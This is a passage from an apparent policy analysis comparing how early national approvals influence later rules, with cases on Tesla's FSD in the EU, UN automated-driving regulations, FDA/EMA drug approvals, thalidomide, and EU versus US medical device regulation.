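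The larger countries therefore had a lot of bargaining power. They objected mainly to a setting that let drivers tell the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Sweden's transport administration urged the committee in April to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to break speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). France announced in July that it would not approve the system as it was, because it allowed speeding and did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Germany shared the concern about speed and thought the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading.

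On 3 November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the car can now do 55. The margin also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, and other speed-related functions are off by default, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). RDW decided that its original approval still covered the altered system, and it notified nine countries that had accepted that approval. Drivers must now hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h, and the car warns inattentive drivers earlier (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

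Germany had offered to vote yes if Tesla changed the name and limited the margin to 10%. France, which had planned its own tests, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal. France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. If the twelve countries, France and Germany all voted yes, 14 states with about 62% of the population would be in favour, still slightly short of both thresholds.

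The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting, and the Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, as Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported. The agenda for the rescheduled meeting lists a possible vote. The Commission has been preparing a draft decision and has indicated that the system needs further technical changes before it can be authorised across the EU.

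So far, this looks more like the game in which a follower holds out than like lock-in. The Dutch approval was easy to change because the speed margin is a software setting, and Tesla needed the votes of large countries more than it needed that setting. Cars in the Netherlands now have stricter limits than RDW first accepted, because other governments refused to copy the original ones.

The Dutch approval has held on the scope of the system, though. The governments that objected bargained over speed, monitoring and the name, but mostly left alone the most important question of whether drivers should be able to take their hands off the wheel in a city while the car decides when to change lanes or turn. Regulation 171 does not allow this. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) points out that the system also seems to go beyond the next round of amendments, which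 the UN was already preparing.

ETSC objects that people get worse at supervising an assisted driving system as it becomes more capable, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not remove it. It also argues that a committee meeting in private should not settle the matter by voting on one company's exemption, and for this reason calls the vote a major policy decision. Supporters can answer that the Commission's proposal would still have to pass at the UN, where Britain, Japan and others have votes. But the proposal would come from a bloc of 27 countries where the system was already legal, which would make the negotiation different from one about a product that nobody uses.

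If the Commission authorises the system and the UN then amends Regulation 171 to match, the Dutch approval will probably have made the UN rule looser on city driving, or at least loosened it sooner. The UN rule could still be stricter on speeding than the original Dutch approval.

### Germany, Japan and UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane and the driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over. Germany and Japan acted on such systems nationally around the time the UN was writing the rule.

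In 2017 Germany changed its Road Traffic Act to let drivers turn their attention from the road while an automated system drove, provided they were ready to take over. The system had to meet international rules for automated driving or hold an exemption under the predecessor of Article 39. The international rules did not exist yet, so Germany had legalised the use of systems that could not yet be approved under them. That summer Audi announced a traffic-jam system for its A8 that would work at speeds up to 60 km/h, but it never activated the system for customers.

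The UN committee agreed the text of Regulation 157 in June 2020. It allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver had at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car began to stop itself. The German law had set no special speed limit, so the UN rule was stricter.

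Japan approved Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot in November 2020, too late to affect the UN text, which the committee had already agreed and which took effect in January 2021. The approval was also more cautious than the text required. Honda's system worked only in congestion, up to about 50 km/h, and the company leased out just 100 cars with it.

| Date | Decision | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | German law on automated driving | No special limit |
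| June 2020 | UN Regulation 157 agreed | 60 km/h |
| November 2020 | Japan approves Honda's system | About 50 km/h |
| December 2021 | Germany approves Mercedes's system under Regulation 157 | 60 km/h |
| June 2022 | UN amends Regulation 157 | 130 km/h |
| December 2024 | Germany approves a faster Mercedes system | 95 km/h |

Germany and Japan influenced the rule mainly by leading the working group that drafted it. The rule compares a car's reactions with a model of a competent and careful human driver, and that model drew heavily on Japanese research. This fits Büthe and Mattli's finding about early participation in committees better than it fits an effect of early approval.

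The amendment of June 2022 more than doubled the permitted speed, from 60 to 130 km/h, and allowed automated lane changes. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the model driver, at about 0.77 times the acceleration of gravity, needs roughly 31 metres to stop at 60 km/h and about 113 metres at 130 km/h. The car therefore has to recognise an obstacle more than three times as far away at the higher speed. The amended regulation still requires manufacturers to prove that their systems can detect obstacles far enough ahead for their operating speed.

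Experience on the road could hardly have justified the change. By then Honda's 100 cars had been in use for little more than a year, and Mercedes had started selling its system in Germany only weeks earlier. Honda's system works only in traffic jams, so it could not have been on all the time. Even if it had been, and each car had driven 10,000 kilometres in that year without causing harm, this would have ruled out only harms more frequent than about one in 330,000 kilometres. The committee must have relied mostly on engineering arguments and tests. Germany, which has the largest car industry in Europe, had pressed for the higher limit.

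The common rule therefore started out stricter than German law and ended up looser than any approval a country had granted under it. More than two years after the amendment, the fastest system Germany had approved was still limited to 95 km/h. Committee work by countries with large car industries explains this better than either the lock-in view or the evidence view.

### The global rules of June 2026

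On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems, including those in cars with no driver. Several countries already had such vehicles on their roads. China had allowed paid rides in driverless taxis since 2022, and it gave the drafters data from its deployments. This is the clearest case of early national approvals providing evidence for a common rule on road vehicles.

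The rules contain few fixed limits like those in Regulation 157. A manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system will not create unreasonable risks. The manufacturer must also let auditors examine how it manages safety, pass tests on tracks and roads, and report on its vehicles once they are in use. The standard is again a competent and careful human driver, an idea carried over from Regulation 157 to a much wider range of vehicles.

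Whether the UN rules are stricter than national rules depends on the country. They require considerably more proof than American self-certification. Under Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles, the authorities must approve each area of operation, and a human supervisor must be able to intervene remotely. In December 2025 China approved its first two car models in which the driver may look away, but limited one to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h. The UN rules do not set such a speed limit for all systems, and countries can still decide where driverless cars may operate.

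The Chinese data could have made the rules stricter or more lenient. A large fleet quickly reveals common problems, such as cars stopping in the middle of a junction, which drafters can then require manufacturers to deal with. But a government that wants to export its cars has a reason to present its fleet favourably, and even 100 million kilometres without a death would rule out only death rates above one per 33 million kilometres. The requirement to report on vehicles in use may matter more in the long run, because it will apply to manufacturers from every country that adopts the rules.

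Adoption is a weak point of the UN rules. China and the United States do not belong to the agreement under which Europe and Japan accept each other's vehicle approvals, so the UN prepared the rules in two versions, one for the agreement's members and one for countries with other systems. A country that votes for the second version commits to starting its own adoption procedure, which may take years or end in a different rule. As with the Basel standards, a government can support the international text and then apply a weaker rule.

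## Do other regulators copy the first approver? Medicines

In vehicle law, one country's approval can oblige the European Commission to propose a new UN rule. Medicines law contains no such duty, so other countries can ignore an approval by the American regulator, the FDA, and any copying is voluntary. Copying is also easier to study in medicines, because companies launch dozens of new drugs every year and the larger regulators publish reports that name the trials behind each decision. Regulators with large scientific staffs tend to accept the same kind of evidence as the first approver but make their own decisions, which occasionally differ. Many smaller regulators copy the first approver's decision.

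### One set of trials, several decisions

A drug company usually runs one set of trials and submits the results to each regulator in turn. Pivotal trials are those a regulator names as the main basis for its decision. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the results and makes a recommendation, and the European Commission then decides for all member states.

The FDA and the EMA usually reach the same decision. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of 107 applications in which the two agencies agreed in 91% to 98% of cases. This is weak evidence that one agency influences the other, since competent reviewers with the same data should usually reach the same answer. By Lau and Seifert's own count, both agencies approved 347 new drugs between 2013 and 2023, while 185 were approved only by the FDA and 42 only by the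 EMA.

The spread of faster routes to approval is a clearer sign of influence. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets drugs for serious illnesses go on sale with less proof. The company has to show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that probably predicts a benefit to patients but is not itself one. It must then confirm the benefit in further trials while the drug is on sale. The EU created a similar conditional route in 2006, and Japan and Australia followed in 2017 and 2018, all without an international agreement. Patients there were also asking for quicker access, so some of these regulators might have created these routes without the American example.

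### Thirty-six cancer approvals

Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, studied 36 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs that the FDA granted before any other regulator between 2019 and 2023. Each was for a new drug against one particular cancer. The study excluded gene and cell therapies, for which Japan has a separate conditional route, and recorded which of the 36 the EU, Australia and Japan had also approved by the end of January 2025.

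The American evidence was limited. Of the 39 pivotal trials, 34 had no comparison group and 38 had fewer than 200 patients. In 37, the main measure was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a set amount. Tumours seldom shrink without treatment, so the response rate can show that a drug has an effect even without a comparison group, but not whether patients live longer. It is also imprecise in small trials. If 30 of 100 patients respond, the true rate could plausibly be between 21% and 40%.

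| | EU | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved, out of 36** | 28 | 20 | 15 |
| **Approved by an expedited route** | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| **Approvals compared in detail** | 28 | 18 | 15 |
| **Same pivotal trials as the FDA** | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| **Same trials, different cut-off date for the data** | 21 | 8 | 7 |
| **Same trials, different patient group** | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| **Same as the FDA on every point** | 1 | 5 | 0 |

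All three regulators largely used the FDA's main measure of benefit. Even counting approvals based on other trials, more than 90% of the pivotal trials used a surrogate endpoint. The regulators differed over which patients to count and how recent the data should be. The EU often counted a broader group of patients than the FDA did, and Japan often limited its analysis to Japanese patients.

The EU typically used later data from the same trial, with a median difference of 136 days according to Kim and colleagues' abstract and 193 days according to their results. The extra months show how long responses last and may reveal side effects that take longer to appear, but they do not supply the missing comparison group. Kim and colleagues suggest that the EU wants more mature evidence, but the later data may also result from a slower review. For the drugs that the EU approved by its expedited route,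 companies applied there a median of 27 days after applying to the FDA, and the EU's review took 419 days, compared with 214 at the FDA. The European decision therefore came very roughly 230 days after the American one, which was long enough for newer data to arrive even if no one had insisted on it.

Most companies therefore applied in Europe well before they knew the FDA's decision. In Australia they seem to have waited for it, since for expedited approvals the median gap between the FDA and Australian applications was 324 days, and the FDA typically took 182 days to decide. Australian rules let the regulator use a trusted foreign assessment as its main evidence, and it may have done so for the five Australian approvals that matched the FDA's on every point. If so, relying on the FDA saved no time, since those five took a median of 394 days, compared with 382 for the other Australian approvals.

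Japan gave 14 of its 15 approvals by the ordinary route, but 10 of those 14 rested on the same trials that the FDA had accepted only for accelerated approval. Japan reserves its conditional route for particular situations, such as rare diseases, so the type of approval is a poor guide to how much proof it required. Kim and colleagues did not compare what each regulator required of companies after approval, which might show whether Japan was stricter than the other two.

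A regulator that had not approved a drug may have refused it, still been reviewing it, or never received an application. The EU's rate of agreement with the FDA is therefore between 78%, if it refused all eight of the drugs it had not approved, and 100%, if it refused none. For Japan the range is 42% to 100%, which is too wide to be informative. The sample also contains only drugs that the FDA had approved, so it cannot show how other regulators would have decided without that approval. Because the comparison covers decisions on individual drugs, the general standard for cancer drugs could have been falling everywhere during those years without lowering agreement.

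### Drugs that never reach the second regulator

The uncertainty about missing approvals matters in practice. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) examined 814 approvals of drugs for rare diseases that the FDA granted between 2011 and 2023. By the end of 2023, the EU had authorised 543 of them for the same use. The other 271, a third of the total, look like cases of disagreement.

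The EU had refused only nine of the 271. Companies withdrew 11 applications during the review, 17 drugs left the European market after authorisation, and the EU suspended two more. Another 30 gained authorisation in 2024 or 2025. Ding and colleagues conclude by elimination that companies had never applied for most of the remaining 202. Drugs from small companies were much less likely to have a European authorisation than those from large companies. A small American firm may not think it worthwhile to negotiate prices country by country for a few hundred patients.

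By these figures, the EU refused 9 of the 571 drugs it decided on, or fewer than 2%. The true level of disagreement is probably higher, because a company that expects a refusal can choose not to apply.

The United States and the EU differed more over which drugs qualify for rare-disease status, which gives a company a period without competition from similar drugs. Of the 543 drugs that the EU authorised, 308 did not have this status there. The EU requires a significant benefit over existing treatments, and it is more reluctant to treat a genetically defined subset of a common cancer as a rare disease. The cancer drug Keytruda repeatedly gained the status in the United States but never in the EU, although the EU authorised it for many of the same uses.

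### Aduhelm and Leqembi

Aduhelm, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease from the American company Biogen, is the best-known case of the two agencies disagreeing about the same data. The drug clears plaques of a protein called amyloid beta from the brain. Biogen ran two trials with more than 3,000 patients in total and stopped both early because they seemed bound to fail. It later found that the drug had slowed the worsening of patients' symptoms in one trial but not in the other.

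Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in any one trial. Its chance of appearing to work in both of two trials is about 1 in 1,600 (0.025 × 0.025), but its chance of appearing to work in at least one is nearly 1 in 20 (1 − 0.975²). One success in two trials is therefore much weaker evidence than two successes.

The FDA's outside advisers rejected the successful trial as the main evidence for approval. The agency then approved the drug in June 2021 by the accelerated route because it judged that clearing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients. Patrizia Cavazzoni, its head of drug evaluation, acknowledged in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that the advisers had not discussed this option. The FDA required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

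The EMA recommended refusal six months later. According to its *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021), nobody had established a link between clearing the plaques and improvement in patients, and some patients' brain scans had shown signs of swelling or bleeding. Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application in April 2022, after the EMA's committee indicated that the data would not be enough (EMA, *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aduhelm (aducanumab)*, 2022).

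The American approval did not produce the evidence it was supposed to, either. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted payment for the drug, and few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would abandon Aduhelm and halt the confirmatory trial, according to *Adieu to Aduhelm*, a report on Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's researchers.

The approval may still have influenced later American decisions. In a comment on that report, a member of the University of Southern California's medical school argued that the FDA had used Aduhelm to set its standard for the whole class of drugs, under which clearing plaques was enough for accelerated approval. The next drug, Leqembi, gained accelerated approval that way, and later gained ordinary approval because a larger trial showed a small clinical benefit. Another commenter thought the FDA had shown foresight,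 because later trials of similar drugs linked plaque removal to slower decline.

The EU judged Leqembi on patients' symptoms. On a scale from 0 to 18, where higher is worse, patients' scores rose by 1.21 points over 18 months on the drug and by 1.66 on a placebo. The EMA first thought the 0.45-point difference too small to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain, and in July 2024 it recommended refusal. In November it recommended approval for a narrower group, leaving out patients with two copies of a gene that raises the risk (EMA (2024)). Leaving these patients out lowered the share of treated patients with swelling from 12.6% to 8.9%, and the benefit was about the same. The FDA warns about the gene but does not exclude these patients.

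### Regulators that copy the decision

A small regulator cannot realistically repeat the American or European assessment of every new drug. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products in Latin American and Caribbean countries* (Durán, Cañás and colleagues, 2021) examines the rules of 20 regulators covering 34 countries, as they stood in 2019 and 2020. Thirteen had a shortcut for drugs that a trusted foreign regulator had already approved. Some recognised the foreign approval without reviewing the clinical data, and others reviewed the data quickly. All 13 trusted the American, European and Canadian regulators. The other seven, including those of Brazil and Chile, had no shortcut.

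Twelve of the 13 countries accept a foreign approval even if it came by an accelerated route, and they keep the drug on sale without further evaluation. Only Ecuador excludes such drugs from its shortcut. A provisional American approval can thus become an ordinary one elsewhere, while the duty to confirm the drug's benefit remains in the United States. If the confirmatory trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug, but Durán and colleagues warn that some countries relying on its decision have almost no capacity to do the same.

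One approval from a trusted regulator is generally enough, even if another trusted regulator has rejected the drug. If three trusted regulators each wrongly approved a useless drug 5% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would approve it about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Regulators who read the same trials tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be between 5% and 14%. Still, adding regulators to a country's trusted list can only make approval easier. Paraguay's list had 15 regulators and Colombia's had 14.

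The lists also allow chains of reliance. Uruguay trusts Mexico's regulator, which accepts American approvals as equivalent to its own. A drug could therefore be on sale in Uruguay because Mexico had approved it, although only the FDA had reviewed the trials in full. Durán and colleagues point out that regulators' databases make such cases hard to find.

The Caribbean Regulatory System, which serves 15 states, limits this risk by accepting only drugs on international health bodies' lists of essential medicines. It recommends each drug to its members, which have 60 days to confirm. Durán and colleagues studied what the rules allow, not how regulators apply them, so copying could be more or less common than the rules suggest. Copying was routine in Argentina, where an earlier study they cite found that up to 80% of the new drugs approved in 2016 had come through recognition of an American or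 European approval.

### Thalidomide

The company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in West Germany in 1957. It was sold without a prescription, and many women took it for morning sickness. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) lists the lack of effective drug laws among the reasons the damage was so great there. The first country to sell the drug therefore hardly approved it at all. Companies went on to sell it in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of the drug's history. By the time they stopped in late 1961, it had damaged the limbs and organs of at least 10,000 children, about 5,000 of them in West Germany.

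The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. Since 1938, its law had required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, found the evidence for thalidomide inadequate and did not change her mind despite lobbying and legal threats (Fraser, Redberg and Melvin, 2025, *The Origins of Regulations for Pharmaceutical Products and Medical Devices*). Some American women still took the drug because the company had given doctors free samples.

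The United States and Europe both then passed stricter laws. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that their drugs worked. It also told the FDA to apply this standard to about 3,400 drugs approved since 1938, although the agency did little about them until 1966. In 1965 the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, banned the sale of medicines without prior authorisation. The European Commission's *2015 marks the 50th anniversary of pharmaceutical legislation in the EU* (2015) attributes much of the impetus for that law to thalidomide.

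A disaster was probably necessary for laws this strict to pass so quickly. US Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was struggling until the news about thalidomide. The 1938 law that Kelsey applied also passed after more than 100 people died from taking a medicine dissolved in a toxic liquid. Fraser and colleagues conclude that both continents regulated mainly in reaction to crises. Histories of regulation are likely to give that impression, though, because they start from the laws that passed and look for their causes, so they tend to miss disasters that led to no law.

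It also mattered that thalidomide's harm was unmistakable. The limb defects it caused were otherwise so rare that individual doctors noticed the pattern. Any harm from the West German hormone pregnancy test Duogynon would have been harder to detect. A 1967 report in *Nature* suggested that it might cause spina bifida, a defect of the spine. A West German study that was following 14,800 pregnancies at the time identified no new drug that caused birth defects. If spina bifida normally occurs in one birth in 1,000 and a tenth of the women had taken the test, about 1.5 cases would be expected among them with a harmless test and 3 with a test that doubled the risk. That difference is too small to notice. The analysis also left out 59% of the pregnancies, many of them among women who had used a hormone test.

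Sweden banned hormone pregnancy tests in 1972, Norway in 1973 and the United States in 1975. West Germany's regulators did not follow them, and Duogynon, a drug used for such tests, stayed on sale there until 1981. It is still disputed whether the drug harmed anyone. West Germany was also slow to implement the 1965 European directive on medicines, and introduced a full authorisation system only with a law passed in 1976.

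### The first Covid-19 vaccine approval

On 2 December 2020 Britain became the first country to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. Britain was still applying EU medicines law, and it used a provision in that law that lets a country permit temporary supply in an emergency. The EU instead used conditional authorisation, which covers all member states and requires a fuller assessment and further data from the company afterwards. The EMA defended this as the more suitable procedure.

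Britain's decision may have hurried the EU, but there is no sign that it changed the EU's requirements. The EMA had planned to give its opinion by 29 December. After the German health minister and others pressed for a faster decision, it moved its meeting forward to 21 December, explaining that the company had sent the data it was waiting for. The Commission authorised the vaccine the same day. Britain and the EU relied on the same trial of about 44,000 people, which had a comparison group and measured actual cases of Covid-19. In 2023 the Commission proposed its own emergency route, but the pandemic as a whole explains that better than Britain's 19-day head start.

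Russia authorised its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before completing a large trial. The EMA began reviewing it in March 2021, and the EU has never authorised it, although Hungary used it under a national emergency permit.

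## Does an early approval yield evidence, and can it be undone? Medical devices and cell therapies

The FDA often approves new cancer drugs before any other regulator does, but medical devices were usually approved in Europe first. For about two decades, companies could sell new stents and implants there well before American patients could get them. Despite this head start, Europe mostly did not produce the evidence that other regulators needed, and European doctors learned a good deal from trials that companies ran to satisfy American law. The EU also took many years to tighten its device rules after a scandal. Japan tried to avoid this problem with cell therapies by giving early approvals an expiry date.

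### Why European approvals came first

A company that wants to sell a high-risk device in the United States, such as a life-sustaining implant, generally has to show the FDA that the device is safe and effective. Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, the company had to show that the device was safe and performed as intended. A stent, a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open, performs as intended if a doctor can put it in place and it opens the artery. Showing that it is effective also requires evidence that patients do better, for example that fewer of them have heart attacks or need a second procedure. That often takes a randomised trial, which can involve thousands of patients and cost tens of millions of dollars.

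Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, trace the difference to the events behind each law. Congress gave the FDA its powers over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured several thousand women. When European governments wrote their directive, they had just finished a long and frustrating effort to harmonise their rules on food and drugs, and they wanted to avoid repeating each other's approvals. They took the same light approach to toys and pressure vessels. The directive was therefore a common rule, agreed partly to make trade easier, and it set a lower baseline than American national law.

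More than 70 private firms called notified bodies certified devices, and a manufacturer could choose any that covered its type of product. *Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices*, a comparison of four systems, points out that these firms worked for profit and that the EU had no device agency comparable to the FDA. This could cause a race to the bottom even if no country changed its law, because a strict certifier risked losing customers to a lenient one. National authorities supervised the certifiers, which reduced the risk but did not remove it.

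The American system was not uniformly strict. The cardiology news site TCTMD reports in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* that the median gap between European and American approval was 36.3 months for new devices that went through the FDA's full review, but only one month for devices that qualified by being substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Orthopaedic devices gained approval faster in the United States than in Europe, according to OrthoBuzz (2016), a blog for orthopaedic surgeons. Even the FDA's full review requires only a minority of manufacturers to run randomised, blinded trials, according to *From Registry to Reality*, a 2025 commentary.

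### Safety alerts and recalls

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the European CE mark between 2005 and 2010. The FDA also approved 206 of them, 129 (63%) after European approval. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first or only in the EU (27%) had been subject to a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for differences such as device type and company size, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices. Because there were so few alerts in the American group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 1.4 and 6.2.

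The sample may exaggerate the difference. It contains only devices with a CE mark, so it includes 103 that the FDA had not approved and leaves out any that companies sold only in the United States. If a device failed soon after its American launch, its maker may never have brought it to Europe, and the failure would be missing from the sample. The statistical model had a separate term for devices approved only in the EU, but this could not correct for the missing American failures.

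Longer time on sale is a less convincing explanation. Every device in the sample received its CE mark within the same six years, so the US-first devices had, if anything, been on sale somewhere for longer, with more time for faults to appear. European launches may still have reached more patients per device, and the listed adjustments did not include the number of patients.

Alerts are also an imperfect measure of harm, because they depend on how readily companies report faults. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review of studies from both sides of the Atlantic, reports that manufacturers' safety notices in Britain rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so much of the rise probably reflects more reporting. Earlier comparisons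 of the EU and US systems came from interested parties. Grennan and Town describe reports by the Boston Consulting Group that found no difference in recalls between devices sold in both markets. The FDA answered with a case study of 12 devices that the EU had approved and it had not. It concluded that four had seriously harmed patients and that the other eight would have failed its test of effectiveness.

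Hwang and colleagues suspect that the devices reached Europe too early in their development. In a press release published by Medical Xpress as *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016), they write that such products are more likely to increase the risk of harm. If so, companies could find the faults in Europe and correct them before the American launch. European patients would then have produced evidence mainly for the manufacturer, and some would have been harmed in the process.

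Little of that evidence became public. Of the 75 devices that Hwang and colleagues classed as major innovations, only 37 had published results from their pivotal trials by 2016, and only 7% had done so one year after approval. British researchers in the systematic review asked the manufacturers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details, including the clinical data behind the European approval, and four manufacturers supplied them. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) could not see the data that the notified bodies had used, so *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* relies on assessments that Austria made before deciding whether to pay for a device.

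### What European doctors learned from American trials

Stents provide the best evidence on who learned what from early approval. Grennan and Town used monthly data on prices and use from 2004 to 2013, covering 416 hospitals in five European countries and 372 in the United States. European doctors could choose from more than three times as many stents as American doctors, and the stents that eventually reached America had been on sale in Europe for an average of 10 months. But European doctors knew much less about most of their stents than American doctors knew about theirs.

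| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number of stents on sale** | 11 | 39 |
| **Stents with a published trial before sale** | 86% | 20% |
| **Typical number of patients in those trials** | 1,313 | 280 |
| **Typical total length of those trials** | 28 months | 19 months |

If 10% of patients in a stent trial need a second procedure, the true rate could plausibly be between 6.5% and 13.5% with 280 patients, and between 8.4% and 11.6% with 1,313. Only the larger trial can therefore tell this stent from a rival with a rate of 8%.

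Some stents were on sale in Europe while their makers tested them in trials for the FDA, and others on sale there were in no such trials. Grennan and Town compared how European hospitals used the two groups. The stents in trials were somewhat better on average from the beginning, but doctors seemed about equally unsure of both groups. Over time, use of the stents in trials rose and became steadier, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Use of the other stents did not rise or become steadier.

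Doctors therefore seem to have learned a lot from American trials and almost nothing from using the products themselves. Grennan and Town are not surprised, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards. They inferred what doctors learned from purchasing patterns, which marketing or habit could also affect, but they tested several such explanations and learning fitted the data best. Hwang similarly told TCTMD that European doctors seem to wait for the American results before recommending a device.

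Grennan and Town then built a model to estimate how much testing would be best overall for patients, hospitals and manufacturers, weighing the value of knowing more about a stent against the cost of trials and the wait for them. The best trials were at least 16 to 17 months longer than those the EU required, and the American requirement was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum. More testing before sale could have raised the total benefit from stents in Europe by 3% to 7%. If the FDA had required no more than the EU did, Europeans would have lost 6.4%, because they would not have had the American trial results.

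Europe had the new products early and also benefited from the tests that the American regulator required of companies. In the earlier example of five countries, the country that goes first runs the trial and the others wait for the result. With stents, the United States waited but produced most of the shared knowledge. If it had simply recognised European approvals, its patients would have had more stents sooner, but companies would have had little reason to run the larger trials.

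Both systems required similar engineering evidence of safety, so the study cannot show what would happen if a regulator dropped that requirement too. Its model also leaves out any effect of stricter testing on whether companies invent new devices. The best trial is longer when the products already available are better, and stents had good predecessors. For a disease with no treatment, waiting does more harm, so the case for early approval is stronger. Grennan and Town also calculate that monitoring after sale could raise the total benefit by 15% to 18% if it were as informative as trials and cost nothing extra. These assumptions are extreme, but the result suggests that early approval itself did less damage than the failure to collect data afterwards.

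### Repairing the European rules

In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer, had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Surgeons had put the company's implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world. The company had hidden the industrial silicone from auditors at TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified its quality system. The FDA had inspected the factory in 2000 and sent a warning letter about the company's saline implants, but the company went on selling implants in Europe for another ten years. In late 2011 the French government advised women to have the implants removed, which required another operation.

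This was fraud, and requiring proof of effectiveness might not have prevented it. The European Commission had also begun consulting on new device rules two years before the discovery. But the scandal made reform much more urgent, and an EU action plan in 2012 led to a draft regulation. The regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017, requires unannounced inspections of manufacturers and more clinical evidence for high-risk devices. It also made the notified bodies requalify under stricter criteria.

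The regulation was supposed to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it for a year because of the pandemic. Devices with certificates under the old rules could at first stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest. In 2023 the EU extended that to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, on certain conditions. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Medical devices*, attributes the repeated extensions to a lack of capacity at the notified bodies. Some devices approved under the 1993 rules may therefore still be on sale more than 18 years after the scandal.

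This kind of lock-in can happen even if no one defends the old rule. Nobody can reassess thousands of products at once, and if the EU had enforced its deadline, hospitals would have lost devices they used every day, most of which were probably sound. The more products a regulator approves on thin evidence, the longer it will take to apply a stricter rule to them.

The EU is now considering loosening the regulation before it fully applies. An evaluation in 2024 and 2025 found that the new rules had improved safety and performance but imposed high and often disproportionate costs, according to the law firm Crowell's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*. Small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the industry. The evaluation also found administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). In December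 2025 the Commission proposed amendments whose stated purpose is to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025).

The proposal would move some devices into lower risk classes, which have lighter checks, and end the requirement to renew certificates every five years, according to the consultant Marcelo Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It would also create special routes for breakthrough devices. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). National governments in the Council must also agree.

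Some of this may be sensible. Patients are worse off if a certificate takes so long to obtain that a small company withdraws a good product. Renewal every five years also matters less if authorities closely monitor devices in use. But that monitoring was the weakest part of the old system, and ending renewals before a better source of data exists would remove one of the few occasions when anyone has to re-examine a device.

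### HeartSheet and Japan's expiry dates

In November 2014 a Japanese law created a separate route for regenerative medicine, which uses living cells or genes to repair the body. If a product appears safe and its benefit can be presumed, the health ministry may grant it conditional approval for up to seven years. The company must collect data from the patients it treats and apply again before the approval expires.

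*Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* (Jokura, Yano and Yamato, 2017) compared this route with ten American and European ones and found that only the Japanese route put a time limit on the approval itself. Companies in the United States had often avoided their duty to collect data after approval, and more than a third of the EU's conditional approvals involved delays or discrepancies. Objections from Congress and patient groups had also reversed American decisions to withdraw a product. With a time limit, the permission ends without anyone having to prove that the product is harmful, as a provisional vehicle approval does once the European Commission has refused it.

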